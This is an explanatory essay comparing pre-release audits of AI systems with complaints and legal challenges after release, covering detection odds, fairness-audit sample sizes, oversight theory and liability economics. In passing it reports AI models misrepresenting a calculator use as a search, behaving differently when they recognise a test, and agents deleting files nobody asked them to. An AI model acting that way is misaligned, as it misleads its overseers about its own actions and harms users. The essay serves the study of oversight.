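# Auditing AI before release and contesting its harms afterwards: what each catches

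## The two strategies and how they differ

People can find unintended faults in an artificial intelligence (AI) system in two broad ways. They can examine the system before anyone uses it, which is called an *ex ante audit*, or they can put it to use and rely on those it harms to notice and object, which is called *ex post contestation*. Most societies already use both for other products. Regulators inspect a new medicine before pharmacies may sell it, while a shop mostly learns about a faulty toaster from the customer who brings it back.

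Besides finding faults, an audit can stop a release, and a successful challenge can win the complainant money. But detection is the first point of comparison, because nobody can block or pay for a failure that nobody has found. Compensation also affects detection, though in a limited way. The hope of payment gives people a reason to complain, but a company that settles quietly with each complainant may keep the underlying fault hidden.

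### What counts as misbehaviour

The most familiar kind of AI misbehaviour is a wrong decision about a person, as when a scoring model rates a reliable borrower as a bad risk. A chatbot can also cause harm through what it writes, by giving dangerous medical advice or making false and damaging claims about a real person. AI agents, which operate software and websites on a user's behalf, can take actions that nobody requested, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep.

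Some people are better placed than others to notice when an AI system has affected them. A borrower who is refused a loan gets a letter, but a person described falsely by a chatbot may never see the conversation. An AI agent's unintended action can affect a stranger who does not know the agent exists. An *affected party* is therefore any person or organisation that bears the consequences of what a system decides or does, whether or not they used it.

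An AI system can also err by acting when it shouldn't or by failing to act when it should. If a fraud detector freezes an honest customer's account, that is a *wrongful action*, whereas letting a theft go through is a *wrongful inaction*. Either error may be a one-off, or it may come from a *systemic fault*, a defect in the system that repeatedly produces the same kind of error.

### Examination before use

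An ex ante audit takes place before a system goes into use, and a new version of an old system counts as new. The developer's own staff may carry out the audit, or the developer may hire a firm or invite outside researchers. In some fields a public authority does the work or requires someone else to. Some writers instead draw the line at the moment harm occurs, because building a system can already hurt people, for instance through poor conditions for the workers who label its data. The start of use is a more convenient line for comparing methods of detection, because the system produces no decisions that someone could contest until then.

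How much an auditor can learn depends on access. An auditor who can only query a loan-scoring model can submit thousands of invented applications, changing one detail at a time to see how the score changes. Access to the training data, the past cases from which the model learned, lets the auditor check whether some kinds of borrower are missing or mislabelled. Access to the model's internal workings can help explain why a score changed. An auditor who receives only the developer's written summary can review that account but can't test the model itself.

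An audit can find a fault before it harms anyone, but the auditor has to design a test that would reveal it, which is easier if somebody has already imagined the fault.

### Challenge after the fact

Contestation doesn't require anyone to foresee a harm, but it depends on arrangements that the affected party usually cannot supply. One is notice that a system was involved. The city of Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, but the public learned of it only in October 2018, through a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. For those twenty months, residents had little chance of objecting to it. The affected party also needs a right to challenge the decision and a forum that will hear the challenge, such as a complaints desk, an ombudsman or a court. Finally, the forum must be able to order a remedy, either a change or a payment.

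The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, contains one such right. Article 22(1), *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are wide. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, such processing is allowed with the person's express consent, when it is necessary for a contract, or when EU or national law authorises it.

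When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, Article 22(3) requires it to provide safeguards. Under the text, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain its own safeguards.

So Article 22(3) gives people a right to challenge a decision, and the human who must intervene provides the beginnings of a forum. How much the person may learn about the decision is open to interpretation. Bayamlioğlu, in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, reads the right as a guarantee of due process that carries concrete duties of transparency. This makes sense, since it is hard to contest a decision without knowing what went into it. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022),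 in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, set out a further dispute over whether Article 22 as a whole is a prohibition or a right of the individual. The difference matters for detection because organisations must obey a prohibition even if nobody complains, whereas a right that people have to invoke protects only those who know there is a decision to contest.

The word "solely" limits the article further, because it excludes decisions in which a person takes a real part. The United Kingdom has replaced the article with Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the regulation, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*. Other rights to challenge apply in particular fields, such as the right to dispute an entry in a credit report or to appeal when an online platform removes a post.

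### The contestation chain: one refused loan

A right to contest decisions reveals faults only when somebody uses it. Suppose a lender's scoring model treats months of parental leave as months of unemployment. A woman with a secure job and a recent leave applies online, gets a low score, and is refused within a minute. The fault is systemic, since every applicant with the same gap loses points for it. For her refusal to lead to a corrected model, the case must pass through a *contestation chain* of six steps: she must notice the harm, trace it to the system, complain, get a real review and win, and then the lender must fix the cause.

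The idea comes from the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the early life of a dispute into "naming, blaming, claiming". Naming means recognising an experience as an injury. The paper's example is asbestosis, which became a basis for compensation only when shipyard workers stopped taking for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. The loan applicant has a similar problem. She knows she was refused, but a mistaken refusal looks the same to her as a sound one, and lenders commonly turn people down. If the model had only raised her interest rate, she would have had even less to notice.

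Blaming means attributing the injury to somebody's fault and believing that something could be done about it. The applicant may blame her own savings. To trace the refusal to the model, she has to learn that a model exists, and preferably that it misread her leave. Claiming comes next, when she takes the grievance to the lender and asks for a remedy. Many people only tell their friends. If the lender rejects all or part of her claim, it becomes a dispute. In this scheme, a delay that she takes for resistance also counts as a rejection.

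From this point, the outcome depends largely on other people. A real review requires someone with the authority to change the result to look at the facts of her employment. Running the model again and reading out the same score is not a review. If the reviewer agrees with her, she gets the loan. The lender can stop there, in which case the next parent with the same gap will also be refused. For the model to be corrected, her case must reach the people who maintain it, and they must recognise it as a sign of a wider defect.

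Felstiner and colleagues wrote that only a small fraction of injurious experiences ever become disputes, and that most of the rest drop out early, before any institution has a record of them. A lender that receives few complaints therefore cannot conclude much about its model. The model may be good, or the people it harms may not know they have been harmed. Researchers also have trouble studying injuries that people have not noticed. Asking shipyard workers about their symptoms, for example, may change what they perceive, and Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, warned that there is no hope of recording many unperceived injuries.

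Unfair loan contracts are an exception. Felstiner and colleagues pointed out that inspecting the loan documents could identify house buyers whom such contracts had injured, even if no buyer had noticed anything. The same inspection would be an ex ante audit if someone made it before the lender issued the contracts.

The people who complain are probably not a fair sample of the people harmed, either. Whether someone perceives an injury, blames another for it and seeks redress depends partly on social position. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that reforms at the late stages of this process, such as waiving court fees, might further advantage people who had already got through the early ones. Acting together can help with some of this. A dozen refused parents who compare notes might spot something that none of them could see alone. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen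 and Suzor, 2024) counts the ability to organise among the conditions for public challenges to AI, because groups can pool knowledge and money.

Real disputes are less orderly than any list of steps. Hammerslev, in *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, drew on 572 articles that apply or refer to naming, blaming and claiming, and found a complex process with many sorting mechanisms, in which a person's surroundings and the people they talk to matter a good deal. The loan applicant might complain first, out of annoyance, and learn from the reply that a model had scored her. It is safest to treat the steps in the chain as things that must all happen, in any order.

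### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have argued since the 1980s over a similar choice in how the United States Congress supervises government agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative, through means such as annual reports and budget hearings, to find violations of its goals and discourage them by its presence. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures, such as access to government information and the right to sue an agency, that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, accuse an agency of a violation and seek a remedy.

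McCubbins and Schwartz thought that legislators would prefer alarms to patrols. As Magazinnik explains in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, their reasoning assumes that members of Congress want re-election, so they look for credit and avoid blame. On patrol, members spend time on agency conduct that may have bothered no voter. When they respond to an alarm, they help a constituent who is already upset and will be grateful. Interest groups also bear most of the burden of watching. On this view, a Congress that holds few inspections may still be supervising its agencies. Cameron and Gordon (2021), summarizing the argument in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, note that the prospect of an alarm may itself keep officials in line.

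A disability benefits scandal shows what can happen when a whistleblower raises the alarm. *Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* (Gelbach and Marcus, 2018) describes David Daugherty, a Social Security Administration judge who granted benefits in 1,280 of the 1,284 cases he decided in fiscal year 2010. A whistleblower told the *Wall Street Journal* about him. Congressional hearings followed, and Daugherty eventually pleaded guilty to felony charges and admitted taking kickbacks from a local lawyer. The share of claims that the agency's judges allowed fell from more than 70 per cent in 2010 to 48 per cent by 2013.

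None of the people who received those benefits had a reason to complain, and the case fits a weakness that later theorists found in the 1984 argument. Cameron and Gordon call whoever raises the alarm a "sentinel", and they draw on work by the economist Canice Prendergast to show what happens when sentinels have their own interests. Students protest a grade that is too low but never one that is too high. Similarly, an agency's clients object when it refuses a benefit and keep quiet when it grants one by mistake. A refused loan applicant may complain, but a borrower whom the model wrongly approved will not, at least until the repayments fall due. Daugherty's conduct came out because an insider spoke up. An insider can sound a fire alarm without being an affected party, so "fire alarm" is a slightly broader term than "contestation".

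Alarms can also ring too often. Cameron and Gordon report, from research on dissenting judges, that sentinels with extreme views may protest at every marginal case until the overseer stops listening. Gelbach and Marcus found a similar problem in disability appeals, where federal judges had complained for years about the quality of the agency's decisions. They searched congressional publications from 2007 to 2017 and found no hearing that those court decisions had prompted. They observed that an alarm that sounds constantly becomes background noise. Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that even when an alarm is heard, legislators must sometimes step in for the mechanism to work, and that scholars knew far less about when they choose to.

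Contesting AI decisions resembles fire-alarm oversight in nearly every respect. Pre-release audits resemble patrols less closely. Like a patrol, an auditor looks for problems without waiting for a complaint, but a patrol inspects an agency that is already at work, while a pre-release audit ends before the system makes its first real decision.

### The developer's own monitoring

The closer equivalent of a patrol is the monitoring that AI developers do after release. They log their systems' outputs, sample conversations, run automated filters over the traffic and look for agents that have strayed from their instructions. This is neither a pre-release audit, because the system is already in use and the failures found may already have hurt someone, nor contestation, because no affected party has challenged anything.

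The distinction is easy to miss when a company says it "found" a problem after launch. Suppose the lender's analysts see in the monthly figures that approvals for recent parents have collapsed. Monitoring caught the fault if they noticed it themselves, but if they looked because forty parents had written in, contestation caught it and the analysts confirmed it. Credit for the discovery should go to whoever noticed first. Otherwise, every complaint a company takes seriously will look like a success of its internal controls.

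Monitoring can detect failures that no affected party would ever report, and it covers the system's behavior under real conditions, which an audit can only imitate. It is limited because the developer decides what to log and how closely to look, and may have commercial reasons not to look very closely. An applicant refused by the system has no such reason to overlook a failure, but she sees only her own case.

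## The odds that each strategy catches a failure

Simple probability partly explains why audits and complaints find different faults. An audit examines a limited number of cases closely. Contestation draws on every case in real use, but most harms never reach a ruling. The rates in the worked examples below are illustrative, and a real system's rates could be very different.

### Rare failures

Suppose an AI system goes wrong once in every 100,000 uses, and an auditor tries it N times before release. If p is the chance of a failure on one run, the chance that the run goes well is 1 − p. The chance that N independent runs all go well is (1 − p)^N, so the auditor sees at least one failure with probability

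1 − (1 − p)^N

If the failure has a probability p of 1 in 100,000 per run, a test of 10,000 runs has about a 9.5% chance of triggering it. A test of 100,000 runs has a 63% chance, and the auditor needs about 300,000 runs to reach 95%. Once people use the system a million times a day, the failure occurs about ten times a day.

Drug safety specialists use the same arithmetic in reverse. Under their "rule of three", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, if none of the n patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is 3/n. So 300,000 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability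 on deaths and injuries, which would take existing fleets tens or even hundreds of years.

Language models are much cheaper to test, but the same limit applies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It also warns that a million samples are unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The formula again gives a chance of about 9.5%.

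These figures assume that the auditor recognises every failure that occurs in its runs. The research paper on OpenAI's method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), divides the problem into simulating enough conversations and making the audit sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in them. If a grader spots only half of the failures, the auditor in the example needs 600,000 runs instead of 300,000.

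The formula also uses the failure rate in the test, which may differ from the rate in real use. The largest error in OpenAI's forecasts for its GPT-5.4 model was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents the action as a search. The forecast from simulation was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2. A 95% chance of seeing the behaviour would take about 176,000 runs at the simulated rate and about 8,500 at the real one. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

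Another difficulty is that a system may have many rare failure modes. Suppose it has a thousand, each with a rate of 1 in 100,000. Together they cause failures in about 1% of uses. An audit of 10,000 runs would reveal about 95 of them. If the developer fixed all of those, the other 905 or so would still cause failures in about 0.9% of uses.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a way to decide when to stop testing. Their method builds on the old statistical problem of estimating, from the animals recorded so far, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species. After every test session, it updates an upper bound on the chance that the next session will bring a new type of failure. They tried it on records of real coding sessions with AI agents, which they had sorted into 538 categories of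 failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to push the bound below 10%, which is a lax standard because it allows for a new type of failure in almost one session in ten. When a cheap automatic grader did most of the checking, only 896 sessions needed a reliable label, but the total rose to 8,943.

Auditors can improve their odds by choosing inputs that are likely to cause trouble. If a set of hostile prompts triggers the failure once in a hundred tries, about 300 tries give a 95% chance of seeing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predicted failures that had not yet occurred in the test. They estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a bad answer, even when the model usually refused, and found that the highest of these probabilities grew predictably as the number of prompts increased. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at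 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But both approaches require the auditor to know what kind of failure to look for.

### From harm to upheld complaint

For contestation, the calculation follows the contestation chain. Suppose that half of the people whom a system harms notice the harm, 60% of those trace it to the system, and 10% of those complain. A reviewer then upholds 30% of the complaints. The share of harms that end in a finding is

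0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.009

or 0.9%. Each figure is a share of the people who got through the step before, so one weak step can undo the rest. If nobody can trace the harm to the system, the product is zero, however fair the reviewers are.

Heavy use can make up for a chance as low as 0.9%. If c is the share of harms that end in a finding, the chance of at least one finding in N uses is 1 − (1 − pc)^N. In the example with ten failures a day, an upheld complaint comes about once every eleven days, and the chance of at least one within 33 days is about 95%, ignoring the time that a review takes. But the system harms about 110 people for each one who wins. A system with the same failure rate but only a thousand uses a day would take about thirty years, on average, to produce its first upheld complaint. So contestation should find rare failures mainly in products with very many users.

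In practice, how often a harm leads to a court case varies a good deal with the type of harm. Miller and Sarat's *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* used a January 1980 telephone survey of about 5,000 American households to follow problems involving roughly $1,000 or more. People took 71.8% of their grievances to the other side, but only 29.4% of their grievances about discrimination. Of those discrimination claims, 73.5% became disputes, and 3.9% of those disputes reached a court. Multiplying these shares shows that about 0.8% of discrimination grievances ended up in court, compared with about 5% of grievances in general.

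However, most people who win do so without going to court. About 42% of the discrimination claims fully or partly succeeded, which is roughly 12% of the grievances. The worked example gives a lower success rate, which may be too low for large losses. But the survey started with people who already blamed somebody, so it left out harms that nobody had noticed or traced. Felstiner and colleagues thought noticing might be the critical step, because the amount of disputing in a society may depend more on what people first perceive as an injury than on their later decisions.

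### Gaps between groups

Suppose a lender's model approves 50% of men and 45% of equally qualified women. A woman who is refused can't detect the gap from her own refusal, because the model also refuses half of the men. Of every hundred women who apply, five lose a loan they would have got at the men's rate, but nobody can say which five. Contestation fails at the noticing step because these women can't tell that they were harmed.

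An auditor can find the gap by comparing many decisions, as long as the sample is large enough to rule out luck. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a general formula. For equal numbers of men and women, with approval rates a and b, the number of cases the auditor needs from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

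The figure 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, which is the chance of declaring a fair model unfair. The figure 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual decisions vary. With a = 0.50 and b = 0.45, n is about 1,560 cases per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, a ten-point gap would take about 385 cases per group, and a one-point gap about 39,000.

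Comparing letters doesn't help a small group much. A dozen women and a dozen men would have about a 6% chance of a statistically significant result, compared with 5% if there were no gap. A large file of complaints would consist almost entirely of refusals, but the comparison also needs approvals.

The auditor may need fewer cases if the model uses an applicant's sex directly, because a few pairs of invented applications that differ only in sex could expose the fault. If the model instead disadvantages women through something correlated with sex, such as a history of part-time work, both applications in each pair will get the same result, and the auditor has to count outcomes across many cases again. Singh and colleagues add that the sample should represent the people who will face the model's decisions.

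An audit may include too few people from a small group to detect a failure that affects them. *KAISEN* (2026) audited models that predict clinical risk by comparing errors across groups of patients. In its simulation, 8,000 patients per group gave a 73% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 in the error measure. None of the audit's 78 groups was that large. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

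*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a group is below a certain size, no disparity, however extreme, can reach statistical significance. If a system refuses 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before an auditor can show that it fares worse, because the chance of 35 refusals in a row by luck is about one in forty. An audit may therefore clear a system of discrimination against a small minority when the group had too few members for the audit to detect any.

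### Five properties of a failure mode

These odds depend largely on five properties of a failure mode: whether its victims can see it, whether they can trace it to the system, how often it happens, whether anyone can reverse the harm, and whether it happens in tests as it does in use.

Some failures are more visible than others, even to people looking directly at the output. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. When something went wrong, the user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of cases, a clear sign in 12%, and mixed signals in the rest. The share of failures with no overt sign fell to 50% in conversations where the user wrote more than once. Some silent users may have noticed the error and left, so these figures probably overstate how often people miss one. Newer models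 failed much less often on a sample of the same prompts, but most of the remaining failures were still of the silent kind. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users tend to be experts and can often check whether the code works.

Traceability is a problem for the affected party but hardly for an auditor, who already knows which system is being tested. Someone may know they lost a job offer but never learn that it was because a chatbot gave the employer false information. Visibility also matters less in an audit because the auditor can compare outputs with known correct answers.

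Both strategies are more likely to catch a failure that happens often. An audit needs the failure to be common among its runs, whereas contestation can catch a very rare one if the system is used enough times.

A late discovery is worth more when the harm can be reversed, which neither formula takes into account. If the 110 people harmed for each upheld complaint have each lost a social media post, the company can restore the posts, but if they have followed dangerous medical advice, the finding may protect only later users.

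How closely tests match real use affects only the audit's odds of catching a failure, since contestation deals only with real use. Tests can differ from real use because the test environment is unrealistic, as with calculator hacking, or because users do things that testers never tried. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Predictions

The table combines these properties into predictions about which strategy should catch which failures.

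| Type of failure | Example | Ex ante audit | Ex post contestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, visible and traceable | A filter removes lawful posts about breast cancer | Should catch it, if the test includes such posts | Should catch it quickly |
| Rare, visible and traceable | An AI agent deletes a user's files once in 100,000 tasks | Should usually miss it, unless testers target it | Should catch it in heavily used products, after many harms |
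| Frequent, but invisible in any single case | A lender's model approves 50% of men and 45% of equally qualified women | Should catch it, if the groups are large enough | Should miss it, unless someone pools the cases |
| Frequent and visible, but hard to trace | A chatbot's false statements cost people job offers | Should catch it, if testers check for such statements | Should mostly miss it |
| Rare, and invisible or untraceable | A chatbot occasionally gives a slightly wrong drug dose | Should usually miss it | Should miss it |
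| Common in use but absent from tests | An assistant fails only after weeks of work with the same user | Should miss it | Should catch it only if users can see and trace it |

The predictions in the last column are less reassuring than they look for irreversible harms, because contestation catches the failure only after the damage. A developer has the strongest reason to search for a rare failure before release when nobody can undo its effects, and repeating ordinary cases is a poor way to find it.

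Contestation should also reveal more cases where a system wrongly acted than cases where it wrongly failed to act. People whose posts are deleted can usually see that they are gone, but someone threatened in a post that a filter left up may never see it. An audit avoids this bias if the auditor includes both kinds of case.

Two findings would count against these predictions. If people rarely dispute obvious errors in their own records, visibility and traceability matter less than the table implies, and the difficulty of complaining or distrust of the review may matter more. If audits often miss failures that are common in real use, their main weakness is the choice of tests, and running the same tests more times will help little.

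## Economic and legal arguments for testing first or relying on claims

Audits and complaints can reduce harm even when they catch nothing, because a developer that expects to pay for a failure may prevent it. Economists have studied this effect by comparing two ways of controlling accidents: safety regulation, which sets conditions a firm must meet before it starts an activity, and liability, which makes the firm pay after it has hurt someone. An audit that a system must pass before release is a kind of regulation. Contestation works like liability if a successful challenge costs the developer money.

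### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is better for society: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the victims would sue, and what each approach costs to run.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, illustrated the importance of knowledge with the example of someone who chops down a tree in the backyard and hits a neighbour's garage. No regulator could know much about that particular tree, so it makes sense to leave the precautions to its owner, who will have to pay for any damage. But regulators can easily find out how to pasteurise milk, and their experts may understand some health and environmental risks better than firms do. With AI, neither side has all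 the knowledge. A developer knows its own model better than an official does, but it may know little about the hospital or bank that will use it.

Liability gives a firm no reason to guard against losses beyond the value of its assets, which a hotel fire or dam collapse might cause. It also does little to deter harm when nobody is likely to sue. A person with lung cancer may not know whether the cause was their workplace, medical X-rays or neither. Some harms take years to appear, and others are spread over so many people that no victim would find a lawsuit worthwhile.

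Liability has lower running costs because courts need to act only when something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to check every firm, including those that would never have hurt anyone.

Shavell thought existing law roughly follows these factors, since it mostly leaves everyday accidents to the courts and regulates serious hazards to health and the environment. He did not claim a close fit, because interest groups also influence what governments regulate.

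### The model

Shavell's model covers the first three factors. A firm spends an amount x on care, which for an AI developer might mean more testing or cleaner training data. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra unit of care helps less than the one before. An accident does harm h, which differs between firms. Each firm knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h varies across firms. The ideal level of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

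x + p(x)h

A firm should keep spending on care until another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected harm. A firm that could do more harm should therefore spend more.

Under liability, the firm minimises its own costs instead:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that the victim sues, h is the harm, and y is the firm's assets. The term min(h, y) means that the firm pays the smaller of the harm and everything it owns. If q is below 1 or y is below h, the firm takes less care than it should. Firms that could do more harm take more care, but only until the harm exceeds their assets.

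A regulator that cannot tell how much harm each firm might cause has to set one standard for all of them. The best it can do is require the care that would be ideal for a firm with average potential harm, which is too much for safer firms and too little for more dangerous ones.

In the model, everyone who sues wins, but real complainants often lose, so q is better read as the chance that the firm ends up paying. The payment may also be far below h. A platform that restores a wrongly deleted post loses almost nothing, so it has little reason to avoid further mistakes.

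### An example with two firms

Suppose p(x) = 0.1e^(−x). A firm that takes no care has a 10% chance of an accident, and each unit of care cuts that chance by about 63%. Firms are equally likely to have h = 100 or h = 1,000, and all have enough assets to pay. The ideal level of care is then ln(0.1h). Under liability, a firm counts only the share q of the harm, so it spends ln(0.1qh) on care.

| Arrangement | Care if h = 100 | Care if h = 1,000 | Average cost of care and harm |
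|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal care | 2.30 | 4.61 | 4.45 |
| One standard for all | 4.01 | 4.01 | 5.01 |
| Liability, q = 0.8 | 2.08 | 4.38 | 4.48 |
| Liability, q = 0.2 | 0.69 | 3.00 | 6.84 |
| Liability, q = 0.8, with a standard of 2.30 | 2.30 | 4.38 | 4.47 |

The single standard is costly because it makes the safer firm overspend by 1.70 and lets the more dangerous one underspend by 0.60. Liability avoids that problem and comes close to the ideal when q = 0.8, but it gets worse quickly as lawsuits become less likely, and the two approaches tie when q is about 0.41. If victims almost never succeed, liability has no effect. At the 0.9% success rate in the earlier contestation chain example, neither firm would spend anything on care, and the average cost would be 55.

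Firms' lack of assets can weaken liability as much as a shortage of lawsuits can. If both firms own only 100, the more dangerous one takes no more care than the safer one, and the average cost under liability rises to 8.95 even with q = 0.8.

In principle, courts could make up for a low q by ordering firms to pay more than the harm they caused. If only one victim in five sues, a payment of five times the harm restores the right incentive. But the more dangerous firm would then need assets of 5,000 to pay, and someone would still have to sue.

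### Combining a standard with liability

The cheapest realistic arrangement in the table combines liability with a low standard. When q = 0.8, the threat of a lawsuit leads the safer firm to take slightly less than ideal care, and a standard of 2.30 makes up the difference. The more dangerous firm already spends 4.38, so the standard doesn't affect it. A regulator acting alone would have to set the standard at 4.01, but with liability it can set a much lower one because the threat of a lawsuit makes the more dangerous firm spend more than the standard requires.

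Adding a standard to liability saves only about 0.01 per firm when the probability of a lawsuit, q, is 0.8, because liability already works well at that level. The saving is larger when lawsuits are less likely. At q = 0.35, liability alone costs 5.26, the best single standard alone costs 5.01, and a standard of 2.30 combined with liability costs 4.86.

When q is below about 0.30, liability adds nothing to regulation. With q = 0.2, for example, the threat of a lawsuit makes the dangerous firm spend only 3.00, so the regulator does best to keep the standard at 4.01. Both firms then exactly meet the standard, and the average cost is 5.01 with or without liability. But if every victim sues and every firm can pay, liability alone produces ideal care and a standard is unnecessary.

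Shavell's example has the same pattern. Accidents would cost between $10,000 and $100,000, depending on the firm, and the best single standard requires $86.12 of care. If firms have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard to combine with liability falls to $70. If they have $60,000 in assets and face a 50% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard stays at $86.12 and liability makes no difference.

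Shavell also considered the case where a regulator understands a risk better than firms do. If firms underestimate the risk, they take too little care even when a lawsuit is certain, which strengthens the case for regulation. If they overestimate it, liability alone may lead them to take more than enough care. A regulator might have this advantage in AI if it collected reports of failures from many developers, each of which knew only about its own.

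The model leaves out the costs of audits and lawsuits, which could change the result. In the two-firm example with q = 0.8, liability alone leads to about one lawsuit for every 180 firms. Liability would therefore cost more to run than auditing every firm only if a lawsuit cost more than about 180 times as much as an audit. The low standard saves only about 0.01 per firm, so an audit that cost more than that would cancel the benefit.

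Audits are worth more if they reveal how dangerous each firm is. Shavell's regulator sets a single standard only because it doesn't know each firm's h. If it knew h, it could require ideal care from every firm and lower the average cost from 5.01 to 4.45.

### Rules for the trained model

Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, argue that algorithms let regulators examine decision rules before they are used. A bank cannot fully describe in advance how its loan officers will decide, but once it has trained an algorithm, it has a complete decision rule that a regulator can examine before the first customer applies.

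In their framework, the timing of a rule is separate from the timing of scrutiny. A rule can concern what happens before training (such as which data a developer may use), the trained model, or the results once the model is in use. Scrutiny is the check on whether the developer complied, and it can happen at the stage the rule concerns or at any later one. For instance, a regulator could forbid lenders to use data on race but check for compliance only if a model in use produces large racial disparities.

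Gillis and colleagues favour rules about the trained model, with a check before deployment if it isn't too expensive. Such rules are less rigid than those set before training, because they can take account of what the model has learned. They are also fairer to the developer than rules about results, which depend partly on luck. A lending model's profits, for example, depend on the state of the economy as well as the quality of the model. A check before deployment can also prevent harm.

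In their example, a lender chooses between a risky model, which lends to many people, and a conservative one. The regulator values the risky model at 5 in a strong economy and −1 in a weak one, and the conservative model at 2 in either. The lender always earns more from the risky model. A quarter of the time, the training data show that the economy will certainly be weak. Otherwise, it has a two-thirds chance of being strong.

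With no rules, the lender always chooses the risky model, which is worth 2 to the regulator on average. A heavy penalty for bad results makes the lender choose the conservative model even when the outlook is good. The regulator's average stays at 2, while the lender's profit falls from 4 to 2.5. But if the regulator inspects the trained model and the training data, it can forbid the risky model only when the economy is certain to be weak. This raises the regulator's average to 2.75, minus the cost of inspection, and the lender's profit is 3.75.

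The main caveat is the cost of inspection. In this example, an inspection before deployment is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.75. Real inspections may require access to the training data and a close study of a complex model, whereas results are often easy to measure. A regulator can save money by keeping the rule about the trained model but checking compliance only after a bad result. In the example, bad results occur a quarter of the time, so the average cost falls to a quarter of the cost of always inspecting, and an inspection that costs up to 3 is worthwhile.

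This cheaper method works only if someone notices the bad result. A lender's accounts show which borrowers defaulted, but not which applicants rejected by the model would have repaid. The delay also makes the method unsuitable for irreversible harms.

Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that a moderate penalty for bad results, like inspection, would stop the lender in the example from using the risky model when a weak economy is certain. The penalty would be less reliable if the training data left more doubt and the lender could lose only a limited amount. Judging results without inspection may also be enough if the training data closely resemble real use, because luck then matters less.

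Modern models are also often too complex to understand in full, so inspectors may have to work from a simplified description. If that description groups the risky and conservative models together because they behave alike in most cases, the inspection will miss the difference that matters. Inspectors therefore need to know in advance where the developer's interests and the public's are likely to conflict.

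### The legal case for acting first

Many legal scholars doubt that people harmed by AI will be able to sue, for reasons collected in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023). An opaque system makes it hard to prove what caused a harm, and its programmers may not have foreseen what it would do. Expert help makes a case expensive. Some harms are also latent, meaning they have not yet happened when the risk arises. If a company leaks personal data, the identity theft may come years later, and many courts have dismissed data breach cases because they expect the harm to have occurred already.

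Other harms are diffuse. Kolt (2024) argues that developers have little incentive to install safeguards against damage to public information or political institutions, because the damage falls on others. In Shavell's terms, q, the probability that an injurer is sued, is close to zero for such harms, so liability has almost no effect on how much care developers take.

Kaminski describes a medical algorithm that hospitals and insurers in the United States used to choose patients for extra care. In 2019, researchers reported that it selected less than half as many Black patients as it should have. The algorithm used past spending as a measure of medical need, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill. Patients it passed over had no way of seeing this. The researchers found the fault by comparing risk scores with actual illness, and a developer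 could have made the same comparison before release.

One objection is that harms too vague for a lawsuit may also be too vague for a test. Kaminski points out that regulators can set a limit for a toxic chemical more easily than they can require an AI system to be fair, because people disagree about what fairness means. The objection is weaker for errors an auditor can count, such as wrong doses of medicine. An auditor can also test for a gap in approval rates once someone has decided how large a gap is acceptable. But that decision is political, and Kaminski warns that experts may make it as if it were a technical judgment.

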